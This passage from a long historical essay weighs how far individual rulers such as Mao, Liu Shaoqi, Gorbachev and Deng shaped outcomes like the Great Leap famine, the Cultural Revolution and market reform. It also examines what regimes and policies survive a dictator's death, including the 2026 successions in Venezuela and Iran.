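Meng and colleagues list estimates of 16.5 million famine deaths (Ansley Coale, 1981), 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) and 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). James C. Scott, reviewing books on the famine in the London Review of Books, gives a range of 30 to 45 million.

All these figures are estimates of excess deaths, those beyond the number expected in normal years, so they depend on the death rate a historian treats as normal. China had about 650 million people, so lowering that rate by one per thousand adds 2.6 million deaths over four years. Historians also differ on how many deaths officials failed to register, and on whether to count only 1959–61 or to start in 1958. Dikötter started with Cao's count of 32.5 million, drawn from local histories, and raised it by about two-fifths after comparing it with party archives. According to passages that Econlib (2011)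 quotes, his total includes at least 2.5 million people whom officials and militias beat or tortured to death, and these deaths are the hardest to attribute to miscalculated quotas.

### Mao, the system or his colleagues

Dikötter holds Mao directly responsible, writing in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. His most quoted evidence is Mao's remark at a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959 that it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Other historians who have read the minutes, including Anthony Garnaut, argue that Mao was talking about industrial projects and wanted to cancel half of them so that the others would have enough materials. The surrounding remarks support that reading, so the quotation is poor evidence that Mao meant people to starve. Mao's order at the same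 meeting to collect up to a third of the grain is better evidence of what he was willing to risk.

In *Tombstone* (2008), Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist whose father starved to death in 1959, blames the totalitarian system for the famine and estimates that 36 million people died. In his account, officials obeyed their superiors without question and had unlimited power over those below them, so orders passed down easily but bad news seldom passed up. This explains why false reports were so common, but not why the same system stopped the famine in 1961.

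Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *China's Road to Disaster* (1999) that Mao dominated colleagues who mostly went along willingly. In 1956, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the party's leading economic planner, had slowed a burst of investment. Mao attacked them for it in early 1958, both criticised themselves, and Zhou then worked for the Leap. At Lushan, Mao praised Zhou for having since stood firm. Zhou and Chen's caution in 1956 suggests that a leadership without Mao would have set lower targets in 1958.

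Dikötter's evidence about the leadership's debates removes any doubt that Mao and his colleagues, including Zhou and Liu, knew about the famine and acted too late, according to Kingston (2010) in *Mao's famine was no dinner party*. China Law & Policy's *Book Review* adds Dikötter's finding that China, at Zhou's urging, exported grain to repay its foreign debts early. Dikötter accepts that the full picture is not yet known, as The New Republic's *The Monster* notes, and much of the central party archive remains closed.

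### What Liu did with more freedom

In the spring of 1961 Liu spent several weeks in the villages of Hunan, his home province. The following January he told a conference of seven thousand officials that peasants there blamed the disaster three-tenths on nature and seven-tenths on human error. The government sent workers back to the villages, let households cook for themselves again and sometimes ignored the black market in food. In 1962 Liu, Chen Yun and Deng Xiaoping went further and supported letting households farm plots under contract, as many villages had already begun to do. Mao stopped this late that summer and told the party never to forget class struggle.

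The retreat is the best evidence of how Liu would have governed, because he acted on it against Mao's known preferences and later suffered for it. But Mao had agreed to the first steps in late 1960, and Liu's views in 1962 reflected a famine that nobody had seen in 1958. In 1959, Liu had joined the attack on Peng in Mao's presence. The retreat is therefore weaker evidence that Liu would never have started the Leap than that he would have stopped it sooner.

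Deng said in 1980 that he, Liu and Zhou had not objected to the Leap. He wanted to preserve Mao's standing and the party's, which gave him a motive to spread the blame, but he was also incriminating himself.

### The Cultural Revolution

Mao came to believe that the men who had led the retreat would abandon the revolution after his death. In *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals describe how he prepared his attack in secret. In November 1965 a Shanghai newspaper published an article criticising a play about an honest official whom an emperor had dismissed. Mao had revised the article without telling most of the Politburo, and he later said the dismissed official stood for Peng Dehuai. Li Rui also traces the Cultural Revolution to Lushan.

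In June 1966, when students began to denounce their teachers, Liu and Deng sent teams of officials into the universities to keep the movement under party control. Mao withdrew the teams in July. In August he wrote a poster calling on people to "bombard the headquarters", and he reviewed huge parades of Red Guards, the student groups that had formed to defend him. The party expelled Liu, and he died in detention in 1969.

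The Cultural Revolution is much stronger evidence of one man's importance than the famine. Almost any leader in Mao's place would have wanted more steel and grain, but a successor such as Liu would have had no reason to turn students against the party organisation through which he ruled. When several marshals and vice-premiers protested in February 1967, Mao silenced them. Within a month of his death in September 1976, his successors arrested his closest radical allies, including his widow, Jiang Qing. In its official verdict of 1981, the party blamed Mao together with many other leaders for the Leap, but said that he had initiated and led the Cultural Revolution.

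Mao could not have started a movement as large as the Cultural Revolution alone. Jiang Qing and the defence minister Lin Biao helped him, Zhou Enlai kept the government running for him, and many students and workers had real grievances against local officials. But none of them could have started it without him, because the Red Guards attacked senior communists in his name.

### Deaths that Mao did not order

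Most of the killing in the Cultural Revolution did not follow instructions from Beijing. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimated in *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014) that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died, based on the published histories of 2,213 counties and cities. The highest estimate is three million, according to Evans (2010) in *Utopians*. Local governments compiled the county and city histories, and some left out deaths that embarrassed them, so Walder compared the totals with internal investigations and surveys.

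Walder found that authorities restoring order caused the vast majority of deaths in the Cultural Revolution, and that Red Guards and rebel factions killed far fewer people. Most victims died in campaigns from 1968 in which soldiers and new local committees hunted for "class enemies". In *Agents of Disorder* (2019) he explains how the factions formed. In January 1967 Mao called on rebels to seize power from local governments, then ordered the army to support "the left" without making clear who that was. Different units backed different groups, and each side kept fighting largely because it feared what the other would do if it won.

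Some of the worst killings happened with even less direction from Beijing. In Dao county in Hunan, local officials and militiamen murdered more than 4,000 people in the late summer of 1967, most of them from former landlord families, after rumours that these families were planning a revolt. Historians have found no order from Beijing, and troops eventually stopped the killing. But Mao had destroyed the local governments that might have prevented it. He could also end disorder when he chose to, as in the summer of 1968, when he sent workers and soldiers to take over the universities.

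### Which harms needed Mao

A chairman with Mao's power but the aims of Liu Shaoqi or Zhou Enlai would not have started the Cultural Revolution, and the disorder in which the killings of 1967 and 1968 happened would not have occurred. Those killings did not depend on Mao wanting the victims dead, since local officials already regarded former landlords as enemies and had persecuted them since the early 1950s.

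Mao's power to silence people who tried to correct him is enough to explain the worst year of the famine. He had understood the danger of taking too much grain and had begun to retreat, so the outcome at Lushan did not depend on unusual beliefs about farming or a wish to see peasants starve. Another chairman with the same authority and the same anger at criticism could have done as much harm. Mao's values still mattered, because he put his standing and his targets ahead of checking whether Peng was right.

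China would probably have had some hunger even without Mao's decisions in the Great Leap. Its leaders agreed on collective farms and on feeding the cities first, and their grain quotas could not adjust to a bad harvest. But when local harvests failed in 1954, the government sent relief, though not in proportion to the losses, and no mass famine followed.

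## Gorbachev and Deng as reformers

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985, and Deng Xiaoping was the most powerful man in China by the end of 1978. Gorbachev allowed contested elections and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Deng kept the Communist Party in sole charge but let markets replace much of the planned economy. Both men had risen through systems that rewarded officials for leaving things as they were, so their careers are good evidence on whether one person can change a state's course.

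### The nine other men

Konstantin Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, the third Soviet leader to die in 28 months, leaving ten full members of the Politburo. Archie Brown, an Oxford specialist in Soviet politics, compared their views using meeting transcripts, their memoirs and later interviews. In *Gorbachev and Perestroika* (2010), he concludes that Gorbachev was the only reformer among them.

The men observers most often named as Gorbachev's rivals were Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old head of the Moscow party, and Grigory Romanov, who was 62 and oversaw the defence industry. Neither had shown any interest in changing the political system. Another Politburo member, Heydar Aliyev, said in 1990 that none of them had known Gorbachev would be a reformer. They chose him because he was young, energetic and already the party's second secretary.

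The reactions of Gorbachev's colleagues to his reforms are better evidence of their views than their silence before 1985. In October 1987 Gorbachev showed the Politburo a draft speech that included the phrase "socialist pluralism". Aliyev called pluralism an alien concept. Anatoly Lukyanov, a party secretary, said that communists "will not divide power with anyone". Gorbachev had replaced many of the Politburo's members by then, but Brown finds that he was still more radical than most of the men he had promoted.

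In *Mikhail Gorbachev* (2021), Brown writes that no other member of the 1985 Politburo would have chosen democracy or raised hopes of independence in Eastern Europe. In his counterfactual, Gorbachev dies in December 1984 instead of the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. The economy, the party and the arms race would have been the same, but somebody else would have succeeded Chernenko.

The main weakness in this argument is that Gorbachev's record up to 1985 would not have led anyone to predict what he did by 1989. Brown accepts that Gorbachev's views became much more radical in office, and another leader's might have too. But Gorbachev had shown some signs of reformist views before 1985. In 1979 Zdeněk Mlynář, a Czech reformer who had studied law with him in Moscow, described him to Brown as "open-minded, intelligent, and anti-Stalinist". In December 1984 Gorbachev gave a speech on ideology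 that hinted at reform. Nobody has found similar signs for Grishin or Romanov.

Some of the alternatives to Gorbachev would not have ruled for long. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, died in July 1989 and Grishin in 1992, though Romanov lived until 2008. A younger successor to Gromyko or Grishin would have faced a worse economy and might have reformed. Brown's case is therefore much stronger for the years up to 1990 than for the next two decades.

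### What economic decline explains

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth make the strongest opposing argument. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), they argue that the Soviet Union pulled back abroad mainly because it could no longer afford its position. In the decade before 1985, the American economy had grown about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share, and foreign aid took another 2 percent. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were also rising.

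Western firms were increasingly sharing research and spreading production across countries, and the Soviet Union was also cut off from this. The change was greatest in electronics and aerospace, which mattered for weapons. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made more than 8.6 million. Soviet governments had closed the gap in rockets and nuclear weapons in the 1950s by concentrating resources on them, but the economy was growing quickly then.

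Gorbachev's early policies fit this account well. He began by planning higher military spending for 1986–90 and escalating the war in Afghanistan, hoping that faster growth would pay for both. He made deep cuts only when that growth did not happen, and in December 1988 he announced that he would remove half a million troops without waiting for a treaty. His budget had probably changed more than his values between 1986 and 1988.

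If decline forced the retreat, hardliners should have felt the pressure too, and Brooks and Wohlforth found that many did. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, joined the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991. Asked years later whether the Soviet Union had needed to get out of the Cold War, he said "Absolutely". Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who killed himself after the coup failed, had written that the country's economic capacity for confrontation was exhausted. Both men blamed Gorbachev for what followed, so they had reason to claim the old policy could have continued.

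Robert English, a political scientist who had traced the new Soviet thinking to intellectuals' contacts with the West, replied in the journal *International Security* in 2002. He mainly objected that officials can admit a problem without accepting a particular solution. A hardliner who thought defence cost too much might have wanted stricter discipline at work, a pause in the arms race, or a harder bargain with Washington. English also thought that much of the hardliners' acquiescence came from the obedience any general secretary could expect.

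Yazov's career supports English's argument. Gorbachev made him defence minister in 1987, after a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, an embarrassment that led to his predecessor's retirement. Because Yazov owed his post to Gorbachev, his record as minister is weak evidence of what the army would have done under Romanov.

Gorbachev inherited slow growth in 1985, but the economic crisis of 1990 was partly a result of his response to it. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the budget deficit grew from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 14 percent in 1990. Falling oil prices contributed, but so did his investment drive and his campaign against alcohol, which cost the state a large amount of tax revenue.

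Brown adds that there was no economic crisis in 1985. The United States had been further ahead in the 1950s and 1960s, when Soviet leaders responded by arming faster and, in 1968, by invading Czechoslovakia. This shows that weakness does not always lead to retreat, but a country growing at 5 percent can afford responses that a stagnant one cannot, so some retrenchment was likely under almost any leader after 1985. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, had already held down the growth of military spending.

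### Eastern Europe in 1989

A government can cut its army without giving up its allies, so Moscow's refusal to use force in 1989 needs a separate explanation. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Brezhnev's Politburo had privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81, when the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said that the quota for interventions abroad was exhausted. On this view, Moscow had decided before Gorbachev took power not to defend its empire with its own troops.

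Brezhnev's colleagues still wanted to keep Poland in the Soviet bloc, so they pressed the Polish communists to crush Solidarity themselves, and General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981. This was cheaper for Moscow than an invasion, although the Soviet Union then had to support Poland with subsidised loans. In 1989 Gorbachev could have urged the Eastern European governments to suppress their own opposition in the same way. That August the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called for joint action to keep Solidarity out of government in Warsaw. In East Germany, where several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers were stationed, some leaders were willing to shoot demonstrators. Gorbachev kept the soldiers in their barracks and gave the hardliners no encouragement.

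Gorbachev had already told the United Nations in December 1988 that every nation, without exception, had the right to choose its own system. The following month, his close ally Vadim Medvedev warned him of a coming crisis in Eastern Europe. Brown quotes an account in which Gorbachev replied that "they will have to decide for themselves how they will live."

Economic decline is a poor explanation for Gorbachev's public promise not to use force in Eastern Europe. People in Hungary and Czechoslovakia had put up with their governments largely because they expected Soviet tanks if they rebelled. The threat still worked after the Politburo had privately dropped it in Poland's case, because nobody outside the leadership knew. A declining empire has every reason to keep up such a bluff, since it costs almost nothing.

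In a reply to the historian Mark Kramer, Wohlforth accepts that theories based on power do not rule out intervention by a declining empire. He argues that they suggest such an empire would strongly prefer not to intervene when its leaders wanted to restore the economy at home. That is reasonable, but others had used the same kind of history to expect the opposite. Katz's *The Decline of Soviet Power* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that nothing in the Russian state's tradition suggested it could "accept imperial decline gracefully". Kennedy thought that overextended multinational empires had retreated to their own ethnic base only after defeat or exhaustion in a great war.

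Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim to explain every decision, and they accept that ideas may explain the finer ones. The most important outcome in the dispute is the peaceful end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, and if it depended on one of those finer decisions, it was mostly due to Gorbachev. Another general secretary would probably have sought arms treaties and eventually left Afghanistan, but would have been much less likely to let six allied governments fall within a few months.

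### Deng, Hua and the start of reform

Deng's part in China's reforms is harder to isolate, because several other leaders wanted some of the same changes. Ezra Vogel's *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China* (2011), the fullest biography, portrays him as a general manager without a blueprint. Deng decided which experiments to protect, chose capable men to run them, and had enough standing with the army and the party's veterans to keep the coalition together. In 1977 he restored competitive university entrance examinations. He insisted that China learn from richer countries, and he visited Japan, Singapore and the United States within about four months in 1978–79.

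Vogel also thinks Hua Guofeng, whom Mao picked as his successor, deserves more credit than he usually gets. Hua led the party from October 1976. His government sent officials abroad to study foreign economies, planned large purchases of foreign factories, and discussed foreign loans and export zones in 1978, before Deng had displaced him. Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *China's New Economic Policy Under Hua Guofeng* (2011) that Hua and Deng largely agreed on economic policy, and that the party later made Hua look like a Maoist obstacle. The usual contrast between the two men is suspect because the winners of a succession struggle usually write its history.

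Household farming did not start with Deng either. In late 1978, eighteen families in the village of Xiaogang in Anhui, a province that had suffered badly in the famine, secretly divided their collective's land. That December a meeting of the Central Committee, which the party now treats as the start of reform, issued a draft policy that still forbade farming by household. The Anhui party secretary, Wan Li, protected the villages that farmed this way anyway. Deng praised them in May 1980, after their harvests had improved. By the end of 1983 nearly all of China's villages had adopted household farming.

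Tolstoy's argument that events depend on many people's consent fits China's villages better than Napoleon's sergeants, because each village could act alone and gain immediately. But peasants had divided the land before, in 1956 and again in 1961–62, and Mao had stopped them both times. The peasants' wishes were much the same each time, so the change in leadership made the difference. Chen Yun had also supported household contracts in 1962, so a leader other than Deng could have allowed them.

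Chen, the veteran planner, was the only man whose seniority was comparable to Deng's. His speech at a party conference in November 1978 helped break Hua's authority, and from 1979 he cut back Hua's extravagant investment plans. He wanted markets to work inside the state plan, like a bird in a cage. He distrusted the special economic zones, coastal areas where foreign firms could invest on easier terms, and never visited one.

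If Deng, who was 72, had died in the same month as Mao, Hua and Chen would probably still have bought foreign technology, raised state grain prices, and let many villages divide their land. The special economic zones and the opening to private business would have been much less certain. The best evidence for Deng's importance to these reforms comes from 1992. Chen and his allies had slowed the reforms after the government crushed the 1989 protests. Deng, aged 87 and without any formal office, toured the southern zones and warned that leaders who would not reform should step down. That autumn, the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal.

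### Growth before and after 1976

According to Jones and Olken, China's income per head grew 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after his death. Over 24 years, the first rate raises income by half, and the second nearly quadruples it. The gap of 4.2 points may not be due entirely to the change from Mao to Deng.

One problem is that the second period includes years when Deng was not in charge. By official figures, total output grew by about 8 percent in 1977 and nearly 12 percent in 1978, when Hua was chairman. Some of that growth was recovery from the disorder of Mao's last decade, which had left factories and schools working far below capacity. The famine also lowers the average for the Mao years. And Mao's government left a population healthier and more literate than that of most countries as poor as China, which helped the factories of the 1980s.

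The comparison also uses the wrong alternative. Mao was dead by 1978, so Deng's record should be compared with how China would have grown under Hua or Chen. If growth under them would have been 4 percent (an invented figure), Deng added 1.9 points, and the other 2.3 came from no longer having Mao. Growth data may not distinguish the effect of a great reformer from the effect of an obstructive leader's departure.

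Selection also affects the comparison, because Jones and Olken chose China as one of their more dramatic examples. Annual growth in the countries they studied had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the gap between two 24-year averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from luck alone (the square root of 2 × 6² ÷ 24). A gap of 4.2 points would then occur about 1.5 percent of the time in any one country. But they studied 57 deaths, and if each had two such long periods around it, the chance of at least one gap this large arising by luck would be about 58 percent (1 − 0.985⁵⁷). Luck is an unlikely explanation for China given everything else known about Mao's policies, but the growth figures alone can't exclude it.

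### Reform without a Deng

Plekhanov thought that without a given great man, somebody else would usually have filled his place. Comparing Deng's China with other communist countries is a good test of this claim, because their governments faced similar economic failures at about the same time.

| Country | What happened to markets | Who ruled |
|---|---|---|
| China | Household farming and foreign investment from 1978–80 | Hua, then Deng, after Mao died in 1976 |
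| Vietnam | Market reforms, *Doi Moi* ("renovation"), from December 1986 | Truong Chinh, then Nguyen Van Linh, after Le Duan died in July 1986 |
| Laos | "New Economic Mechanism" from 1986 | Kaysone Phomvihane, in power since 1975 |
| Cuba | Farmers' markets closed in 1986, limited private trade from 1993 | Fidel Castro until 2006, then his brother Raúl |
| North Korea | Markets spread during the famine of the 1990s, and the state tried to curb them in 2009 | Kim Il-sung until 1994, then his son Kim Jong-il |

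Laos and Vietnam both turned to markets without a leader of Deng's standing. Laos is the clearest evidence against the need for a reformer, because Kaysone, who had tried to collectivise farming in the 1970s, turned to markets himself when that failed. In Vietnam the change did follow a ruler's death, but Truong Chinh, the successor who prepared it, had been one of the party's strictest ideologues and had attacked household contracts in the 1960s. Vietnam also had inflation of several hundred percent, and local officials had been quietly breaking the rules for years.

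The reforms in China, Vietnam and Laos were not independent of one another. Laos depended on Vietnam, both relied on Soviet aid that Gorbachev wanted to reduce, and both could see what was happening in China. One country had to reform first, and China's success made it easier for others to argue for reform. Even so, a turn to markets seems to have needed only a leader willing to permit it.

The rulers of Cuba and North Korea were unwilling to reform. Castro closed Cuba's farmers' markets in the same year that Vietnam and Laos opened theirs. When Soviet aid ended, the Cuban economy shrank by about a third, and he still allowed as little private trade as he could. North Korea's government let hundreds of thousands of people starve without giving up collective farming.

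Different circumstances could also explain part of why China, Vietnam and Laos allowed markets while Cuba and North Korea resisted them. Most people in the first three countries were peasants, who could raise output as soon as they controlled their plots, while Cuba and North Korea were much more urban. North Korea's rulers also had a rich capitalist rival across the border, and may have feared that opening the country would end with absorption by the South. But Kim and Castro also had more personal power than any leader in Hanoi, where a committee governed. Many different people could have allowed markets, whereas in a personalist regime one man could refuse them for decades. If so, individual leaders matter more when they block reform than when they introduce it.

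### A result that Gorbachev did not want

Gorbachev meant to renew socialism and keep the Soviet Union together. By the end of 1991 the union had split into fifteen states and the Communist Party had lost power.

Gorbachev had far more control over some policies than others. Brown estimates that a general secretary could change foreign policy by replacing a handful of people, and Gorbachev had done so within a year. Economic reform needed the cooperation of scores of ministries, regional party secretaries across the country, and factory managers who benefited from the old system. His political reforms then took away the authority he might have used to force them to comply. In Brown's account, perestroika became a movement from below after the contested elections of 1989, and neither Gorbachev nor his conservative opponents could control it.

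Deng's economic path would have been hard for Gorbachev to copy because Soviet farms and factories differed from China's. Soviet collective farmers received wages and pensions, and few were eager to take on their own plots. The two men also differed in what they would do to stay in control. On 4 June 1989, the day Solidarity won its first seats in a partly free Polish election, Chinese troops cleared the centre of Beijing on Deng's orders, killing at least hundreds of people. Zhao Ziyang, the Chinese party's general secretary, had opposed martial law and lost his post. Most of the party's elders, including Chen Yun, sided with Deng, so another leader in his place might well have given the same order.

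Gorbachev's reluctance to use force had limits. Soviet troops killed more than a hundred people in Baku in January 1990, after he had declared a state of emergency there. A year later they killed fourteen in Vilnius, in an operation he denied ordering. Both times he stopped well short of the violence needed to hold the union together by terror.

Gorbachev's case counts against the simple claim that a ruler's values decide how a country ends up. He wanted a reformed socialist union, but the union collapsed. His values explain much better why he refused to shoot enough people to hold it together. A general secretary with the same aims and fewer scruples might have preserved the Soviet Union for years longer. One who shared Gorbachev's scruples but never allowed free elections might not have had to choose between violence and collapse.

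## What outlives a ruler

A state usually outlasts its ruler, though Gorbachev lived for thirty years after the Soviet Union broke up. When it does, the ruler's lasting influence depends on what his successors keep. They may keep the regime, meaning the group in power and its rules for governing, but reverse his policies, even while they still display his portrait in government offices.

### When a dictator dies in office

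In *When Dictators Die* (2016), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They compared them with autocrats who lost power in other ways, such as coups, revolts and term limits, and set out the main figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

| What happened | After a death in office | After other exits |
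|---|---|---|
| Same regime in power the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Same regime in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| A coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| Where the regime fell, share replaced by another autocracy | 70% | 54% |

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the difference to the interests of the people around the ruler. Those people had supported him rather than challenged him, and they could lose their privileges if they fought over the succession. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution, but it went smoothly to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev.

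The comparison understates the danger a ruler's death poses to his regime, because a revolt often removes both in the same week. A fairer test compares how often regimes fell soon after the death with how often they fell once the succession was over. About 13 percent fell by the year after the death. Another 11 percent fell over the next four years, or about 3 percent a year of those still standing. A ruler's death therefore seems to raise the risk of collapse about fourfold for a short time. The estimate is uncertain because these percentages represent only about ten and nine regimes. The true increase may also be smaller, because the weakest regimes presumably fell first.

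Personalist regimes were the most fragile. About 22 percent of them collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of autocracies that had a strong party or a politically active army.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at autocrats who had ruled for at least twenty years and left power after the Cold War, by any route. A year after they left, the same regime was in power in 45 percent of cases, a new autocracy in 31 percent and a democracy in 24 percent. When an autocrat had ruled for less than twenty years, democracy followed 48 percent of the time. For long-serving personalist rulers aged 65 or over, the figure was 8 percent, probably one or two countries.

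They attribute the difference to what long-serving rulers do to stay in power. Such rulers sideline competent officials and crush independent organisations, which leaves a democracy little to build on. Some of the difference may be due to selection, though, since an autocrat can last twenty years in a country that already had few independent organisations. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz did find that repression tends to ease within five years of a long-serving ruler's exit, but it also tends to rise towards the end of a long rule, so part of the easing is a return to its earlier level.

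### Regimes that survive and policies that do not

Most regimes survive a ruler's death, yet Jones and Olken found that economic growth changes unusually often after autocrats die. Both can be true because a party can stay in power and still change its policies substantially.

| Ruler and year of death | Did the regime survive? | What successors dropped | What they kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalin, Soviet Union, 1953 | Yes | Mass terror and the war in Korea | One-party rule, central planning, collective farms |
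| Francisco Franco, Spain, 1975 | No, his own officials dismantled it | Dictatorship and the ban on parties | The monarchy he had restored |
| Ahmed Sékou Touré, Guinea, 1984 | No, the army took over within days | The ruling party and the constitution | Rule by one man |
| Samora Machel, Mozambique, 1986 | Yes | State socialism and one-party rule | The ruling party, Frelimo |
| Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran, 1989 | Yes | The rule that only a top-ranking cleric could lead | Government by clerics |
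| Kim Il-sung, North Korea, 1994 | Yes | Very little | Nearly everything, including his family's rule |

The Soviet Union shows the contrast most clearly. Three weeks after Stalin's death, the government announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, nearly half of those in its camps and colonies. In April it admitted that the police had tortured a group of doctors into confessing to a plot against the leadership. Most political prisoners had to wait longer for release, but the state never returned to mass executions.

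Stalin's successors had a personal reason to end the terror, because each of them had been a possible victim under him. Kindness is not needed to explain the change. Lavrenty Beria, who proposed the amnesty, had run Stalin's police, and the others had signed death sentences too. The others still had Beria shot in December 1953, but when Georgy Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955 and Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964, both survived and lived into retirement.

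The Korean War also ended within five months of Stalin's death. The talks had stalled over prisoners who refused to go home. Within two weeks of his death, the new Soviet leaders told Mao and Kim Il-sung that they wanted a settlement, and the two sides signed an armistice in July. China and North Korea were exhausted, so the war would probably have ended soon anyway. But Stalin had encouraged them to hold out, and the timing suggests he delayed the peace.

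*Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) argues that the Soviet regime's "label persisted" while its character changed substantially. This is true of the terror but less true of the economy. Collective farms lasted as long as the Soviet Union, although millions of people had died because of them. The officials who managed the farms and the grain supply depended on collective farming for their jobs, whereas hardly anyone in the leadership gained from a terror that might reach them next.

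Machel's successors in Mozambique could change policy but could not quickly undo the damage. According to Jones and Olken, income per head fell by an average of 7.7 percent a year during his eleven years in power, which amounts to a total fall of almost 60 percent (1 − 0.923¹¹). After his death it grew by 2.4 percent a year, and at that rate it would take about 37 years to return to its starting level. Figures from a country at war are unreliable, but even if income fell half as fast, the recovery would take many years.

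The fall under Machel and the recovery under his successor, Joaquim Chissano, were not entirely the two leaders' doing. Most Portuguese settlers left at independence, taking their skills with them, and an insurgency backed by Rhodesia and then South Africa wrecked much of the countryside. Machel had also begun to change course. Mozambique joined the International Monetary Fund in 1984, two years before he died in a plane crash.

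Jones and Olken's account of Iran needs a similar correction. They present the country's growth reversal as coinciding with Khomeini's death in June 1989, and say that his religious view of the war with Iraq reportedly prevented peace talks for years. But Khomeini had accepted a ceasefire in the summer of 1988, comparing it to drinking poison. Part of the recovery therefore came from his own decision, even if another leader might have made it sooner.

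### Two rulers removed in 2026

American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The high court ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and the army backed her, according to AP's *Delcy Rodríguez becomes Venezuela's interim president after Maduro's ouster* (2026). She called the American government "extremists" but offered to cooperate with it a day later.

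The same movement has stayed in power, but Rodríguez has changed who runs it. El Financiero's *Delcy Rodríguez toma el mando* (2026) reported that within two weeks she had reorganised the cabinet and security services and freed dozens of political prisoners. In March she dismissed Vladimir Padrino López, who had been defence minister for more than a decade, according to Excélsior's *Delcy Rodríguez*. MercoPress's *Six months after Maduro's capture* (2026) reported that her 180-day mandate was due to run out on 3 July with no clear plan for what would follow. She said in an interview that she had never wanted to stand in elections, according to Runrun.es's *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones»* (2026).

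It is hard to say how much of Venezuela's new foreign policy comes from Rodríguez's own aims. President Trump had warned that she would probably fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate, and another successor might have given way under the same threat. But Excélsior cites a newspaper report from October 2025 that her envoys had offered Washington a plan to replace Maduro and keep his movement in power. If the report is right, she was willing to change course before he fell.

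In Iran, American and Israeli airstrikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026. About a week later, the clerics' Assembly of Experts appointed his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Hafezi and McDowall (2026) reported in July, in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, that Mojtaba's whereabouts were still a mystery. AFP said in *Mojtaba Khamenei*, published by Space War, that he had issued a dozen written messages repeating his father's confrontational ideology.

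The regime survived partly because it had prepared for such an attack. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune describes how the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, reorganised in 2008 into 31 provincial commands that could act without orders from Tehran. Parchizadeh (2026) argues in *Iran after Khamenei* that the Guards are now becoming the dominant power. If so, the office of supreme leader has passed from father to son, but much of its power has gone to the Guards. The son has not been seen in public, and his written messages are poor evidence of who makes the decisions.

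### How a person's authority becomes an office

Weber also argued that charismatic authority, which rests on belief in one person's gifts, is unstable because it has no obvious heir. When the leader dies, his disciples and officials want to keep their positions and incomes, and ordinary followers want the movement to continue. Personal authority then turns into custom or into offices with rules, a process Weber called the routinisation of charisma.

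He described several ways of finding a successor. Followers may search for a new leader by agreed signs, as Tibetan monks do for a Dalai Lama. The old leader or his closest associates may choose someone, or the position may pass to his family. A ceremony may also attach the special quality to the office itself, as ordination does for a priest, so that people obey whoever holds it.

In 1989, Iran made the supreme leader's authority depend more on the post and less on his standing as a scholar. The constitution had required the leader to be a cleric of the highest rank, which Khomeini was and Ali Khamenei was not. The Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei anyway, and a revised constitution dropped the requirement. That made it easier to replace Khamenei in 2026 with a son who had never held a government position.

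According to Weber, whatever gives a founder's followers a living survives him, and his teaching survives as far as it suits them. The Soviet collective farms fit this account, as does Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's finding that the people around a dictator usually unite after he dies.

Hitler is the usual example of a leader whose authority remained personal instead of becoming part of an office. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune notes that German resistance collapsed almost as soon as he killed himself in April 1945. But Soviet troops were then a few streets from his bunker, so Germany would have surrendered within weeks under any leader. The essay concedes that every plausible case of a regime collapsing because its leader died occurred during a total war or a war for survival.

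Guinea and Tanzania are a better comparison, because neither was losing a war. Anne Meng notes in *Constraining Dictatorship* that both became one-party states after independence, with a legislature and regular elections. In Guinea, Touré's constitution set out no clear succession procedure. He left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and changed defence ministers often. He died during emergency heart surgery in 1984 before the succession was settled, and the army then abolished the party, the assembly and the constitution.

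Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, accepted term limits and a rule that the vice-president would succeed a president who died. He retired in 1985, and his party still governs. Anne Meng argues that such rules work only when they give someone else real power. A vice-president with his own budget and allies can resist a coup but can also threaten the president, so many rulers refuse to appoint one. A party or legislature alone is much less useful, since autocracies had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008.

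*Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021) found that African autocracies that name the vice-president as successor are more likely to have peaceful transitions. This is a correlation, and it may arise because rulers who already feel safe are more likely to agree to such rules. Also, if Tanzania's regime outlived Nyerere because he let others limit his power, its survival is partly an effect of his leadership.

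### Whether a founder's values last

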